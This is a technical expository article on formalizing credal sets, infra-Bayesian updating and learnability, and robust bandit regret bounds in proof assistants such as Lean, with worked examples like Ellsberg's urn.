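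With finitely many ordinary states, a decision theorist can ignore these complications, because sets that give ⊥ no probability are automatically up-closed and the four conditions reduce to the definition of a credal set. With infinitely many states, probability can again escape to infinity, and this construction can put it only at ⊥. Zilberstein and colleagues note that, as a result, no step in their semantics can pick an arbitrary natural number and be sure to finish. *Probabilistic Concurrent Reasoning in Outcome Logic* (2024) uses the same four conditions for programs with several threads, where the open choice is which thread runs next.

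The names in this literature are easy to confuse. Domain theorists usually reserve "convex powerdomain" for a construction by Gordon Plotkin, but Zilberstein's library uses one by Michael Smyth. Smyth's is also called the "upper" powerdomain, although it matches lower expectations. *Isomorphism Theorems between Models of Mixed Choice (Revised)* (2024) describes further models called powercones, which are also convex sets but contain "continuous valuations" instead of measures.

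### HeyVL and the older transformers

HeyVL is a language for stating claims about probabilistic programs so that software can check them. *A Deductive Verification Infrastructure for Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)* (2023) introduces it with a program that sets *y* to *x* or *x* + 1 with equal probability. To show that the expected value of *y* is at least *x* + 1/2, it is enough to check that *x* + 1/2 is at most *x*/2 + (*x* + 1)/2. A tool called Caesar generates such inequalities and passes them to automatic solvers. HeyVL's core has no loops, as *Caesar* (2026) explains, so users have to encode a proof rule for each loop. A wrong encoding could let a false claim pass the check.

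Bøving and Matheja (2026), in *Securing the Foundations of an Intermediate Language for Probabilistic Program Verification*, formalized HeyVL in Lean on top of Mathlib, proved several of these encodings correct, and improved the one for loops. Their work is based on *Markov decision processes*, in which each state offers one or more actions and each action leads to a distribution over next states. A *scheduler* picks an action based on the history. With a fixed scheduler, the process has ordinary probabilities, and Bøving and Matheja use Mathlib's Ionescu-Tulcea theorem to build the distribution over infinite histories.

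They define the worst-case value of a program as the infimum of its expected payoff over all schedulers, and prove that the transformer's rules compute it. This value is a lower expectation, though they don't call it that. Their schedulers never randomize, so the resulting set of distributions may not be convex, but adding the mixtures doesn't change any lower expectation, as with the 61 possible urns.

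Earlier formalizations cover some of this material. Hurd, McIver and Morgan formalized expectation transformers in the proof assistant HOL, and Cock did so in Isabelle, but neither formalization included a proof that the rules agree with a step-by-step model of how programs run. Hölzl proved this agreement in Isabelle, using Markov decision processes. In Coq, Affeldt and coauthors built a monad from nonempty convex sets of distributions that allows open choices among infinitely many options.

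| Work | Proof assistant | Object | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zilberstein | Lean | Convex sets of distributions | Closed and up-closed sets; discrete distributions |
| Affeldt and coauthors | Coq | Convex sets of distributions | Finite support |
| Hurd, McIver and Morgan | HOL | Expectation transformers | No link to step-by-step execution |
| Cock | Isabelle | Expectation transformers | No link to step-by-step execution |
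| Hölzl | Isabelle | Transformers and decision processes | Nonnegative payoffs |
| Bøving and Matheja | Lean | Transformers, decision processes and HeyVL | Nonnegative payoffs; discrete steps; finitely many options for worst cases |

### What a decision theorist can reuse

A Lean project could use Zilberstein's library for composition, whose laws are already proved there, and Bøving and Matheja's for worst-case values over many steps. A lemma equating the infimum over schedulers with the lower expectation over the composed set would connect them. Neither library replaces a general theory of credal sets, which would include the envelope theorem and gambles with negative payoffs.

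Bøving and Matheja's code resolves every open choice in a program the same way, either for the worst or for the best. The maximin rule needs both, because the agent chooses its own actions for the best while the environment's choices go for the worst. A formalizer can handle this by writing the agent's policy into the program, so that only the environment's choices remain open, and then comparing the values of different policies outside the program.

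Their theorem for worst-case choices also requires each state to have finitely many actions and finitely many possible successors. Without this requirement, a proof that takes limits of finite horizons can give the wrong value. For example, if the environment can delay a payoff of 1 by any finite number of steps, the agent always gets the payoff eventually, but some delay outlasts any fixed horizon. The worst payoff by each horizon is therefore 0, and the proof would arrive at 0 instead of 1. A credal set with finitely many extreme points meets the requirement if each extreme point becomes one action and there are finitely many outcomes, but a credal set with a curved boundary doesn't, because it has infinitely many extreme points.

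Both Lean projects give each step a discrete distribution, so drawing a real number from a continuous distribution would need new foundations based on Mathlib's kernels. Learning from observations also needs its own definitions. Bøving and Matheja handle it by dividing one transformer by another, but the ratio of two worst cases is not always the worst case of the ratio.

The probability of never finishing may be useful. If a program finishes with probability 0.9, its final states have a *subprobability* distribution, one whose total is 0.9 instead of 1. Bøving and Matheja have a second transformer, for payoffs between 0 and 1, that counts never finishing as a payoff of 1. The value of a payoff is then its expectation under the subprobability distribution plus a constant 0.1. Infradistributions are also built from scaled probability measures paired with constants.

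## Checking infra-Bayesian theorems

Credal sets can express many infra-Bayesian hypotheses. But when an agent updates a credal set in the way Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel propose, the result is usually no longer a credal set. Their theory therefore uses a larger class, infradistributions. As nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* explains, infradistributions generalize credal sets, which generalize probability distributions.

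### A-measures and infradistributions

An *a-measure* is a pair (*m*, *b*), where *m* is a finite measure on the states and *b* is a nonnegative constant called the offset. The total of *m* need not be 1, so we can write *m* as *λμ*, a probability distribution *μ* times a scale *λ*. The value of a gamble *f* under the a-measure is

$$m(f) + b = \lambda E_\mu(f) + b.$$

The scale measures how much the agent still has at stake under *μ*. The offset is expected payoff that no longer depends on what happens next. For a set *H* of a-measures, the value of *f* is the worst case:

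$$E_H(f) = \inf_{(m,b) \in H} \big( m(f) + b \big).$$

If every member has scale 1 and offset 0, this is the lower expectation over a set of distributions.

Kosoy and Appel first defined infradistributions for continuous gambles with payoffs between 0 and 1 on a compact metric space. Many sets of a-measures give all these gambles the same values, so they use the largest such set. That set also includes some pairs in which *m* is partly negative. For example, let *δₓ* be the point mass at a state *x*. Adding (−*δₓ*, 1) to a member changes the value of *f* by 1 − *f*(*x*), which is never negative, so the new pair can't lower the worst case. A pair is an *sa-measure* if it gives every gamble of this kind a nonnegative value. An *infradistribution* is then a set with these properties:

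- It is nonempty, closed and convex.
- Adding any sa-measure to a member gives another member.
- Its minimal points, which are the members that don't equal another member plus a nonzero sa-measure, are all a-measures.
- The value of a gamble is uniformly continuous in the gamble.
- A sure payoff of 0 has value 0, and a sure payoff of 1 has value 1.

In a later version, Kosoy and Appel allow any bounded continuous payoff, positive or negative. Adding (−*δₓ*, 1) can then lower a value, because *f*(*x*) can exceed 1. Only increases in the offset are guaranteed not to lower a value, so the sets contain only a-measures. This version also covers some spaces that aren't compact, but it requires an extra condition. A formalizer has to choose between the two versions, which can give different results for the same update.

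### Updating on Ellsberg's urn

On Ellsberg's urn, an agent following the maximin rule prefers a bet that pays 1 on "black or yellow" (worth 2/3) to one that pays 1 on "red or yellow" (worth 1/3). Someone then draws a ball and announces that it isn't yellow, which leaves a bet on black and a bet on red. Under Fagin and Halpern's rule, the agent now prefers the bet on red, although the original bets would have paid the same on yellow.

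An agent is *dynamically consistent* if it never reverses a plan in this way. The reversal happens because conditioning discards part of the reason for the original preference. An urn with few black balls has many yellow ones, and "black or yellow" would have paid on those too. Kosoy and Appel's update keeps this information in the offset. If *t* is the proportion of black balls, yellow has probability 2/3 − *t* and would have paid 1, so the update turns the distribution into the a-measure with

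$$m(\text{red}) = \tfrac13, \qquad m(\text{black}) = t, \qquad b = \tfrac23 - t.$$

The bet on black is worth *t* + (2/3 − *t*) = 2/3 for every *t*. The bet on red is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − *t*) = 1 − *t*, which is 1/3 at worst. So the agent still prefers the bet on black, as it did before the draw.

The last step rescales the values so that a sure 0 is worth 0 and a sure 1 is worth 1. Here they already have those values, so nothing changes. If the two bets had instead been on red alone and on black alone, yellow would have paid 0 and every offset would be 0. Before rescaling, red would be worth 1/3, black would be worth 0 and a sure 1 would be worth 1/3. Dividing by 1/3 would make red worth 1.

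| Rule, after learning "not yellow" | Value of red | Value of black |
|---|---|---|
| Condition each distribution | 1/3 | 0 |
| Infra-Bayesian, yellow would have paid 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Infra-Bayesian, yellow would have paid 0 | 1 | 0 |

The middle row matches the result of Dempster's rule, as it would for any belief function when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. If the gamble pays 1 on every state the observation rules out, its lowest payoff on each weighted set is its lowest payoff on the states in that set that are still possible. A set with no possible states left contributes its full weight, because the gamble pays 1 throughout it. Subtracting the weight of those sets and rescaling gives Dempster's rule. Proving this in a formal library could serve as a test of the library's update.

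With yellow paying 1, the updated belief also depends on whether the definition restricts payoffs to between 0 and 1. If it does, the worst *t* is always 2/3, so the updated belief is the ordinary distribution with 1/3 on red and 2/3 on black. If payoffs are unrestricted, a gamble that pays *r* on red and *k* on black is worth *r*/3 + (2/3) min(*k*, 1), so raising the prize on black from 1 to 2 adds nothing to its value.

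The agent's belief about the ball depends on what a colour it has ruled out would have paid, which may seem strange. In the last row of the table, the agent acts as if it were certain of red, although the announcement gave it no grounds for certainty. The updated values are better read as instructions for carrying out the original plan than as opinions about the colour. That is useful in learning theory, because the guarantees compare whole plans from the starting point. One objection is that an agent may reason better later than it did when it made the plan, and would then do well to change its mind.

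### The finite update theorem

The easiest target for a proof assistant is the update with finitely many states. Let *L* be the observed event and *g* the payoff outside it, and write *f* ⋆ *g* for the gamble that pays *f* on *L* and *g* elsewhere. For a value functional *E*, the updated value of *f* is

$$E(f \mid L, g) = \frac{E(f \star g) - E(0 \star g)}{E(1 \star g) - E(0 \star g)}.$$

In Lean, *L* can be a function that gives the chance of the observation in each state, which also covers noisy observations:

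```lean
noncomputable def glue {Ω : Type*} (L f g : Ω → ℝ) : Ω → ℝ :=
  fun ω => L ω * f ω + (1 - L ω) * g ω

noncomputable def update {Ω : Type*}
    (E : (Ω → ℝ) → ℝ) (L g f : Ω → ℝ) : ℝ :=
  (E (glue L f g) - E (glue L 0 g)) /
    (E (glue L 1 g) - E (glue L 0 g))
```

The theorem is that if the denominator is positive, then for any gambles *f* and *f*′,

$$E(f \mid L, g) \le E(f' \mid L, g) \iff E(f \star g) \le E(f' \star g).$$

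The proof is to subtract a number from both sides of the right-hand inequality and divide both sides by a positive number. This uses no property of *E*, so Lean would accept the theorem even if *E* were a meaningless functional.

Checking the connection with sets of a-measures would be more informative. For each pair (*m*, *b*), the update restricts *m* to *L* and adds the expected value of *g* outside *L* to *b*. The value of *f* under the new pair equals the value of *f* ⋆ *g* under the old one, so the infimum over the set is *E*(*f* ⋆ *g*). The value of a sure 0 under a new pair is that pair's offset, so the smallest offset is *E*(0 ⋆ *g*), and subtracting it from every offset leaves none negative. Mathlib already has the finite sums and infima this needs. A project would have to define a-measures, their values and the update, then prove these lemmas.

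Both hypotheses of the theorem matter. If the denominator is 0, Lean's division makes every updated value 0. The denominator can be 0 even for a possible event. On Ellsberg's urn, if red and yellow pay 0, the lower expectation of a bet on black is 0, so the agent can't update on learning that the ball is black. The other hypothesis is that both options have the same payoff *g* outside *L*. Before the draw, a bet on red is worth 1/3 and a bet on "black or yellow" is worth 2/3. Updating each bet on "not yellow", using its own payoff on yellow as *g*, gives 1 and 2/3, which reverses the preference.

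Two further results are easy to add. The first is that updating on one event and then another, with the same *g*, gives the same belief as updating once on both. The second is a version of Bayes' rule for an agent that spreads prior probability over several infradistributions, with the denominator in the update formula replacing the probability of the observation. Suppose the agent gives probability 1/2 to Ellsberg's urn and 1/2 to an urn with 30 balls of each colour. For the second urn, the denominator for "not yellow" is 2/3 whatever yellow would have paid. For Ellsberg's urn, it is 1 if yellow would have paid 1, and 1/3 if yellow would have paid 0. The weight on Ellsberg's urn rises to 3/5 in the first case and falls to 1/3 in the second, although the agent has seen the same thing.

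### The duality theorem

Proofs about infradistributions constantly switch between sets of a-measures and the values they produce. The duality theorem justifies this switching, as the envelope theorem does for credal sets. For the later definition on a compact metric space *X*, it establishes that *H* ↦ *E*_H is a one-to-one correspondence between a class of sets of a-measures and a class of functionals.

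- The sets are nonempty, closed and convex sets of a-measures, with a common bound on their scales. Raising the offset of a member gives another member, a sure 0 has value 0, and a sure 1 has value 1.
- The functionals take a continuous gamble to a real number. They are concave, monotone and Lipschitz (the change in value is at most a constant times the largest change in payoff), and they give 0 and 1 the values 0 and 1.

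Going from sets to functionals is easy, because each a-measure defines an affine function of the gamble, and an infimum of affine functions is concave. For the other direction, given a functional *h*, a gamble *f*₀ and a number *a* greater than *h*(*f*₀), we need an a-measure whose value is at least *h*(*f*) for every gamble *f* and less than *a* for *f*₀.

The pairs (*f*, *r*) with *r* ≤ *h*(*f*) form a closed convex set that doesn't contain (*f*₀, *a*). By the Hahn–Banach theorem, a hyperplane separates the two. The hyperplane can't be vertical, because (*f*₀, *h*(*f*₀)) is in the set and lies directly below (*f*₀, *a*). Solving its equation for the second coordinate therefore gives a continuous linear functional *φ* and a constant *b* with

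$$\varphi(f) + b \ge h(f) \ \text{ for every } f, \qquad \varphi(f_0) + b < a.$$

Taking *f* = 0 shows that *b* is nonnegative. If some nonnegative gamble *f* had *φ*(*f*) < 0, then *φ*(*nf*) + *b* would be negative for large *n*, but *h*(*nf*) is at least *h*(0) = 0 because *h* is monotone. So *φ* is positive, and the Riesz–Markov–Kakutani theorem gives the measure *m*. A second separation argument shows that no two sets in the first class give the same functional.

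Mathlib has the separation theorem and the Riesz theorem for positive functionals. A project would still have to define the two classes and prove that the correspondence preserves each condition. As with credal sets, it would also have to represent measures as linear functionals so that the separation theorem applies. In Isabelle, Hirata's metric has an advantage here because it applies to all finite measures, and the measures in an infradistribution can have any total mass.

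The original definition would take more work. Its gambles have payoffs between 0 and 1, so the proof can't multiply *f* by a large *n*, and *φ* may correspond to a signed measure. The proof would then need a Riesz theorem for signed measures and an extra argument that the minimal points are a-measures. Kosoy and Appel also set *h* to −∞ in that version on gambles outside the permitted range. A real-valued function in Lean can't take that value, so the formalizer would have to use extended reals or restrict the domain.

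Proving the finite case first would be sensible. With *n* states, the separation takes place among lists of *n* + 1 numbers, and MathFin's lemma for recovering coefficients from a linear functional would be useful again. Recovering the envelope theorem would be a good test. If *h*(*f* + *a*) = *h*(*f*) + *a* for every constant *a*, every a-measure in the set has scale 1. If *h* is also positively homogeneous, lowering every offset to 0 never takes a value below *h*, so the distributions alone determine the values. Infradistributions in general need neither property, even with a single state. For example, *h*(*x*) = min(2*x*, 1) gives sure payoffs of 1/2 and 1 the same value, which is impossible for a credal set.

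### Learning from infinite histories

A hypothesis for an agent that acts repeatedly has to cover every policy the agent might follow. Kosoy and Appel's early work uses the name "belief function" for a map from policies to sets of a-measures over histories. The belief functions of Dempster and Shafer are capacities and are unrelated to these maps. A search for the term will turn up work on those capacities, such as Denœux's 2018 review of decision rules, *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*. Brittany Gelb's 2025 sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* avoids the clash by calling the maps *causal laws*. A causal law is *crisp* if its values are credal sets.

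Gelb assumes finitely many actions and observations. The distance between two infinite histories is *γᵗ*, where *t* is the time at which they first differ and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1. An environment gives the probability of each next observation after any history and action. An environment *μ* and a policy *π* produce a distribution *μ^π* over histories. A set of environments defines a crisp causal law Λ, where Λ(*π*) is the credal set that those environments generate under *π*.

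Before proving anything about learning, a formalizer needs to know that Λ(*π*) depends continuously on *π*. If two policies agree for the first *T* steps, each environment gives every history of length *T* the same probability under both. If a gamble's payoffs on any two histories differ by at most the distance between those histories, its payoff can vary by at most *γᵀ* once the first *T* steps are fixed. Its expected values under the two policies therefore differ by at most *γᵀ*. This bound is the same for all environments, so the Hausdorff distance between the two credal sets is also at most *γᵀ*. Gelb's written proof infers convergence of the sets from convergence for each environment separately. That step isn't valid in general for infinitely many environments, which might converge at ever slower rates, so a formal proof should use the uniform bound throughout.

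The learnability theorem is about a countable list of crisp causal laws Λ₀, Λ₁, … and a loss between 0 and 1 that depends on a discount factor *γ*, where a *γ* closer to 1 gives the distant future more weight. The *regret* Rᵢ(*π*) is the worst-case expected loss of *π* under Λᵢ minus the lowest that any policy could achieve. A family of policies, one for each *γ*, *learns* the list if its regret under every Λᵢ tends to 0 as *γ* approaches 1. If some family learns the list and a prior *ζ* gives every law positive probability, then any family that minimizes the prior-weighted worst-case loss for each *γ* also learns the list.

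Let *π_γ* be a family that learns the list and *π\*_γ* one that is optimal for the prior. For any law Λⱼ,

$$\zeta_j R_j(\pi^*_\gamma) \;\le\; \sum_i \zeta_i R_i(\pi^*_\gamma) \;\le\; \sum_i \zeta_i R_i(\pi_\gamma) \;\to\; 0.$$

The first inequality holds because regret is never negative. The second holds because weighted regret and weighted loss differ by an amount that doesn't depend on the policy, so *π\*_γ* minimizes both. The last sum tends to 0 because finitely many laws have nearly all the prior weight, and the rest contribute at most their own weight. Dividing by *ζⱼ* finishes the proof.

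Gelb argues in the other direction, starting with an optimal family that fails to learn some law. The proof uses the dominated convergence theorem to exchange a limit with an infinite sum. That theorem requires each regret to have a limit as *γ* approaches 1, but a regret that doesn't tend to 0 might oscillate and have no limit. Lean would reject the step as written. The direct argument avoids the problem, so the result is still true.

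The direct argument barely uses credal sets, so most of the formalization work would be in the definitions and the proof that optimal policies exist. Much of the probability theory is already available. Degenne describes an approach that focuses on transformations between spaces, with no single space for all random variables. This suits an environment, which is a sequence of kernels from the history and latest action to the next observation. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem turns an environment and a policy into a distribution over infinite histories. A project would have to define causal laws, construct the compact space of policies, and prove continuity and the existence of a minimizer. It would also need the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, which exists in Lean but outside Mathlib.

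Freer's three proofs of de Finetti's theorem, which is also about infinite sequences, give a rough idea of the scale. Together they contain 667 theorems and lemmas in 113 files. An easier intermediate target is the algorithm in Gelb's sequence for finding an optimal policy over a fixed number of steps when each transition is a credal set. The formula for composing lower expectations already provides its main step.

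### Errors that readers and authors have found

Kosoy and Appel published most of the theory as long forum posts, so the comments and later edits are a record of informal checking. Appel had planned to measure the distance between signed measures with the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, but an edit removed that definition because the metric doesn't match weak convergence on signed measures, and the proofs need weak convergence. The revised text uses weak convergence directly. The later definition of an infradistribution avoids the issue because it uses ordinary measures, where the metric does match weak convergence.

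Another comment thread concerns a sign convention. The original definition of an sa-measure requires *b* + *m*⁻(1) ≥ 0, where *m*⁻ is the negative part of *m*. This part is negative in the posts but positive in most textbooks. Appel agreed that the usual convention would be better but had not yet adopted it. A formalizer who copied the formula but used the textbook convention would admit the pair (−*δₓ*, 0), which gives a sure payoff of 1 the value −1. Lean would accept the definition, and the error would show up only when a later lemma turned out to be false.

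A reader also corrected Gelb's posts, pointing out that policies form a quotient of a product space, not a subset of one as the text claimed. A policy is undefined on histories it can never reach, so two functions that differ only on those histories are the same policy. Kosoy agreed. The reader's other objection, that every open set in the product is itself a product of sets, was wrong. With two coordinates that can each be 0 or 1, the set {(0, 0), (1, 1)} is open but isn't a product. A Lean project can avoid the quotient by defining policies on all histories, since behaviour on unreachable ones never affects the distribution.

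Gelb's proof that the space of histories is compact still contains a smaller error. It compares the distance between two histories with a whole number *N* + 1, when it should compare the time at which they first differ. The distance is never more than 1, so the printed inequality can't hold when *N* is positive.

None of these mistakes overturned a main theorem. But the theory's definitions have changed, so it matters which version someone checks. The first account of belief functions had nine conditions, and some of its constructions used an imaginary observation worth infinite reward. Appel later called that account somewhat embarrassing because of its many technical conditions, and reworked its basic concepts.

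### Infra-Bayesian logic

Kosoy's infra-Bayesian logic is a formal language for describing hypotheses. An agent could then give more prior weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. A predicate on a space corresponds to a closed convex set of measures with total at most 1, and the set must contain every measure smaller than one it contains. "And" is the intersection of two such sets, and "or" is the convex hull of their union. The full version is a higher-order logic, which allows predicates on predicates, so the predicates on a space must form a space of the same kind.

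Researchers working with Kosoy looked for a category (a class of spaces with the maps allowed between them) in which all this would work, but couldn't find one. The obvious candidate was compact spaces with continuous maps, but "and" isn't continuous. For example, let one predicate mean "the number is certainly 1/2 − 1/*n*" and another "the number is certainly 1/2 + 1/*n*". For every *n*, their intersection contains only the zero measure, which represents "false". But as *n* grows, both predicates converge to "the number is certainly 1/2", whose intersection with itself is not "false".

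The group tried several repairs. When it allowed discontinuous maps, translating a predicate through two maps in turn could give a different result from translating it through their composition. Enlarging the sets of measures made "and" continuous, but the new setting required maps that never increase distances. In one example, "and" turned inputs 1/2 apart into outputs at least 2/3 apart. Allowing maps that double distances doesn't help, because composing two of them can quadruple a distance.

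The researchers left open whether the difficulty is technical or a sign of a deeper problem. A proof assistant can't help until someone proposes a definition to check. But a first-order version on finite sets works and covers all the examples in their write-up, so a formal project could start there.

### A program without proofs

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, such as repeatedly choosing between two slot machines. The agent stores a finite list of a-measures, updates them by moving payoffs from ruled-out branches into the offsets, and picks the policy with the best worst-case value.

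In their first test, the agent had a single a-measure and so no Knightian uncertainty. In four two-armed problems, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent with the same prior and random seeds. This is a useful check on the code because the update should reduce to Bayes' rule in that case.

In the next experiment, the agent knew only that one arm's chance of paying 1 was between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other's between 0.4 and 0.8, and that the chances could change at every step. It always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 per step. At worst, it averaged 0.3 less per step than the better arm, whereas an agent that always chose the first arm could average 0.5 less. The experiment is weak evidence against Bayesian methods, because each Bayesian agent's prior was concentrated on one combination of extreme values for the two chances. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge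 that an agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

They also tested Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box if it expects the agent to leave a visible $1 behind. If the predictor is right with probability *α*, taking only the closed box is worth 10*α* on average and taking both is worth 11 − 10*α*, so taking only the closed box is better when *α* exceeds 0.55. The agent found the better option on each side of that threshold, but it was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

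The last experiment did involve learning. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the first arm could also give a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had a prior over which arm gave the reward more often, but none over whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents in the table always chose the arm with the higher expected reward.

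| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior in risky worlds, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's regret. Its regret also grows in proportion to the number of steps, so these experiments don't demonstrate the kind of guarantee learning theorists look for.

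The paper by Aryal and colleagues includes no machine-checked proofs. A web search found no Lean work on infra-Bayesianism by them or by Kosoy, Appel or Gelb, but it didn't cover code-hosting sites such as GitHub, where a small project could easily exist.

A formal library could still prove some of what the program relies on. The agent keeps only the corner points of the set of minimal a-measures. Aryal and colleagues justify this by noting that the update, before rescaling, is linear in the a-measure and so can't create new corners. With finitely many states, the proof is short. Every discarded a-measure is a weighted average of corner points, possibly plus something that can't lower a value. The update sends a weighted average to the same weighted average of the updated corner points, so the minimum over the whole updated set is still reached at an updated corner point.

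## Checking a regret bound for robust bandits

Gelb's learnability theorem guarantees that regret tends to 0 but gives no rate. Researchers have proved rates for a simpler problem, in which the agent faces the same choice on every round. In a *bandit* problem, the agent repeatedly picks one of several *arms* and collects a reward. In a *robust bandit*, each hypothesis assigns a credal set over outcomes to each arm, and an adversary picks a distribution from that set on every round.

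### The game and its regret

A robust bandit has a set of arms, a set of outcomes, a class of hypotheses, and a known function *r*(*x*, *y*) that gives the reward for arm *x* and outcome *y*. The adversary first picks the true hypothesis *h*\* from the class and keeps it secret. Each of the *T* rounds then has three steps:

1. The learner picks an arm *xₜ*.
2. The adversary picks a distribution from the credal set *h*\*(*xₜ*).
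3. The learner sees an outcome *yₜ* drawn from that distribution and collects *r*(*xₜ*, *yₜ*).

The guaranteed value *v*\*(*x*) of an arm is the lower expectation of its reward over *h*\*(*x*), and *V*\* is the highest guaranteed value of any arm. The regret is

$$R_T = T\,V^* - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t, y_t)\Big].$$

Suppose arm A has a mean reward anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, and arm B has one from 0.5 to 0.6. Then *V*\* is 0.5, the guaranteed value of B, and the benchmark for 100 rounds is 50. A learner who always plays A has an expected total reward of 40 if the adversary holds A at 0.4, and 90 if the adversary holds it at 0.9, so the regret is 10 in the first case and −40 in the second. Always playing B gives a regret between −10 and 0. A regret bound has to hold for every adversary, so it must be at least 10 for always playing A and at least 0 for always playing B.

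Adversarial bandit theory usually measures regret against a harder benchmark, the best single arm in hindsight. If the adversary keeps arm A at 0.9 and arm B at 0.5 for 100 rounds, a player who always chooses B has a hindsight regret of 40 but a robust regret of 0.

The learner could play B if it knew the credal sets. Suppose the class also has a second hypothesis, under which A's mean is between 0.55 and 0.7 and B's is as before. Under this hypothesis *V*\* is 0.55, and always playing B can lead to a regret of 5 over 100 rounds. A sensible learner tries A and keeps playing it until the average reward is clearly below 0.55. If the first hypothesis is true and the adversary holds A's mean at 0.6 forever, the learner never finds out which hypothesis is true, but it doesn't need to, because it earns more than either one guarantees.

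### Bounds before 2026

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduced the framework as "imprecise bandits" and proved upper and lower bounds on regret for some classes of hypotheses. The upper bound applies to a generalization of *stochastic linear bandits*, in which the mean reward is a fixed linear function of the arm. For these classes, regret over *T* rounds grows in proportion to √*T*, so the average regret per round shrinks like 1/√*T*.

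In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) gave the problem its current name and developed a more general theory. An "arm" can be a whole policy for an episode with many steps, so the theory also covers some reinforcement learning. With *S* states, *A* actions and episodes of *H* steps, they bound the regret over *T* episodes by order *H*√(*S*³*AT*), up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew like *T*^(2/3). For robust linear bandits, they kept the √*T* rate and reduced the dependence on the dimension *Z* of the hypothesis class from *Z*² to *Z*.

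Appel and Kosoy's algorithm keeps an estimate of what each arm does and picks arms by trading off likely reward against information. Credal sets change both steps. An ordinary learner rules out a hypothesis whose predictions are far from the estimate. But if arm A's reward has always been about 0.6, a hypothesis that allows anything from 0.4 to 0.9 still fits, although its range is far wider than the estimate. Appel and Kosoy therefore measure only how far the estimate lies outside the hypothesis's credal set.

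Past averages also make poor predictions. Suppose the adversary holds A at 0.9 for the first 50 rounds and at 0.4 for the next 50. A learner who predicts the running average is too optimistic in each of the last 50 rounds, and the excess adds up to about 17. Over 1,000 rounds split the same way, it is about 170, so it grows in proportion to *T*. Appel and Kosoy avoid this with an estimator that imitates a prediction market. They don't show that the algorithm can run in a reasonable time.

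### Linear constraints and transversality

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a class of robust bandits with a learner that is fast to compute and also has regret of order √*T*, up to logarithmic factors. Arms and outcomes are points in two Euclidean balls, and the reward is linear, *r*(*x*, *y*) = *a*·*x* + *b*·*y*. A hypothesis consists of linear equations

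$$Cy + Bx + d = 0$$

that the mean outcome must satisfy. The adversary can pick any distribution on the outcome ball whose mean does so.

As a small example, let each arm be a number *x* from −1 to 1, each outcome a point (*u*, *s*) in the unit disc, and the reward *s*. The true hypothesis is that the mean of *u* is 0.8*x*. This doesn't constrain *s* directly, but the mean outcome must lie in the disc, so the worst mean reward is −√(1 − 0.64*x*²). That is −1 at *x* = 0 and −0.6 at *x* = 1 or −1. The extreme arms are best because they force the mean of *u* away from 0, which limits how far the adversary can lower the mean of *s*.

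Kosoy and Pathak also need a *transversality condition*. Let *D* be the outcome ball and *K*(*x*) the set of means in *D* that satisfy the equations for arm *x*. For some fixed *S* between 0 and 1, every solution *p* of the equations that lies outside *D* must satisfy

$$\mathrm{dist}(p, D) \ge S \cdot \mathrm{dist}(p, K(x)).$$

In the example, the solutions for *x* = 1 form the vertical line *u* = 0.8, which crosses the disc from *s* = −0.6 to *s* = 0.6. The condition holds for any *S* up to 0.6. If the coefficient were 1 instead of 0.8, the line for *x* = 1 would touch the disc at only one point, and no positive *S* would satisfy the condition.

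The condition matters because the learner can only estimate the equations, and near tangency a tiny error in them can cause a large error in an arm's guaranteed value. Moving the line from 0.8 to 0.81 changes the worst reward from −0.6 to about −0.586, while moving it from 0.99 to 1 changes the worst reward from about −0.141 to 0, about ten times as much.

### A growing ellipsoid

Let *w*(*x*, *y*) be the vector (1, *x*, *y*), which has *q* coordinates. In terms of *w*, the true equations define a linear subspace. A mean outcome *m* is feasible for arm *x* exactly when *m* lies in the outcome ball and *w*(*x*, *m*) lies in the subspace. In the disc example, *w* = (1, *x*, *u*, *s*), and the subspace contains the vectors whose third coordinate is 0.8 times the second.

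Each new true mean would reveal another direction in the subspace, but the learner sees only noisy outcomes, so no observation can establish a direction for certain. Kosoy and Pathak's learner records its evidence in an ellipsoid, the set of vectors *w* with *wᵀV*⁻¹*w* ≤ 1 for some matrix *V*. The ellipsoid is long in directions that the outcomes have supported and thin in the others. An outcome counts as plausible for an arm when *p_V*(*x*, *y*), the value of *wᵀV*⁻¹*w* at *w*(*x*, *y*), is at most 1.

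Their first algorithm plays in blocks of *n* rounds, with one arm per block. The ellipsoid starts as a ball of radius 1/√*n*, too small to contain any *w*(*x*, *y*) when *n* is above 1, because the first coordinate is 1. Each block works as follows:

- If some arm has no plausible outcome, play it. Otherwise play the arm whose worst plausible outcome is best.
- At the end of the block, average the outcomes. If the average was not plausible, add *wwᵀ* to *V*, which stretches the ellipsoid to include it.

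The learner is optimistic because an outcome counts as plausible only once there is evidence for it. Every arm therefore looks at least as good as it is, up to an error of order 1/√*n*. If a block's average was already plausible, the reward was at least as high as the learner expected, so the average reward was at least *V*\* minus about 1/√*n*. Otherwise, the block may have gone badly, but this can happen only about log *n* times. Ignoring logarithms, the total regret is at most about *n* + *T*/√*n*, and *n* = *T*^(2/3) makes both terms *T*^(2/3).

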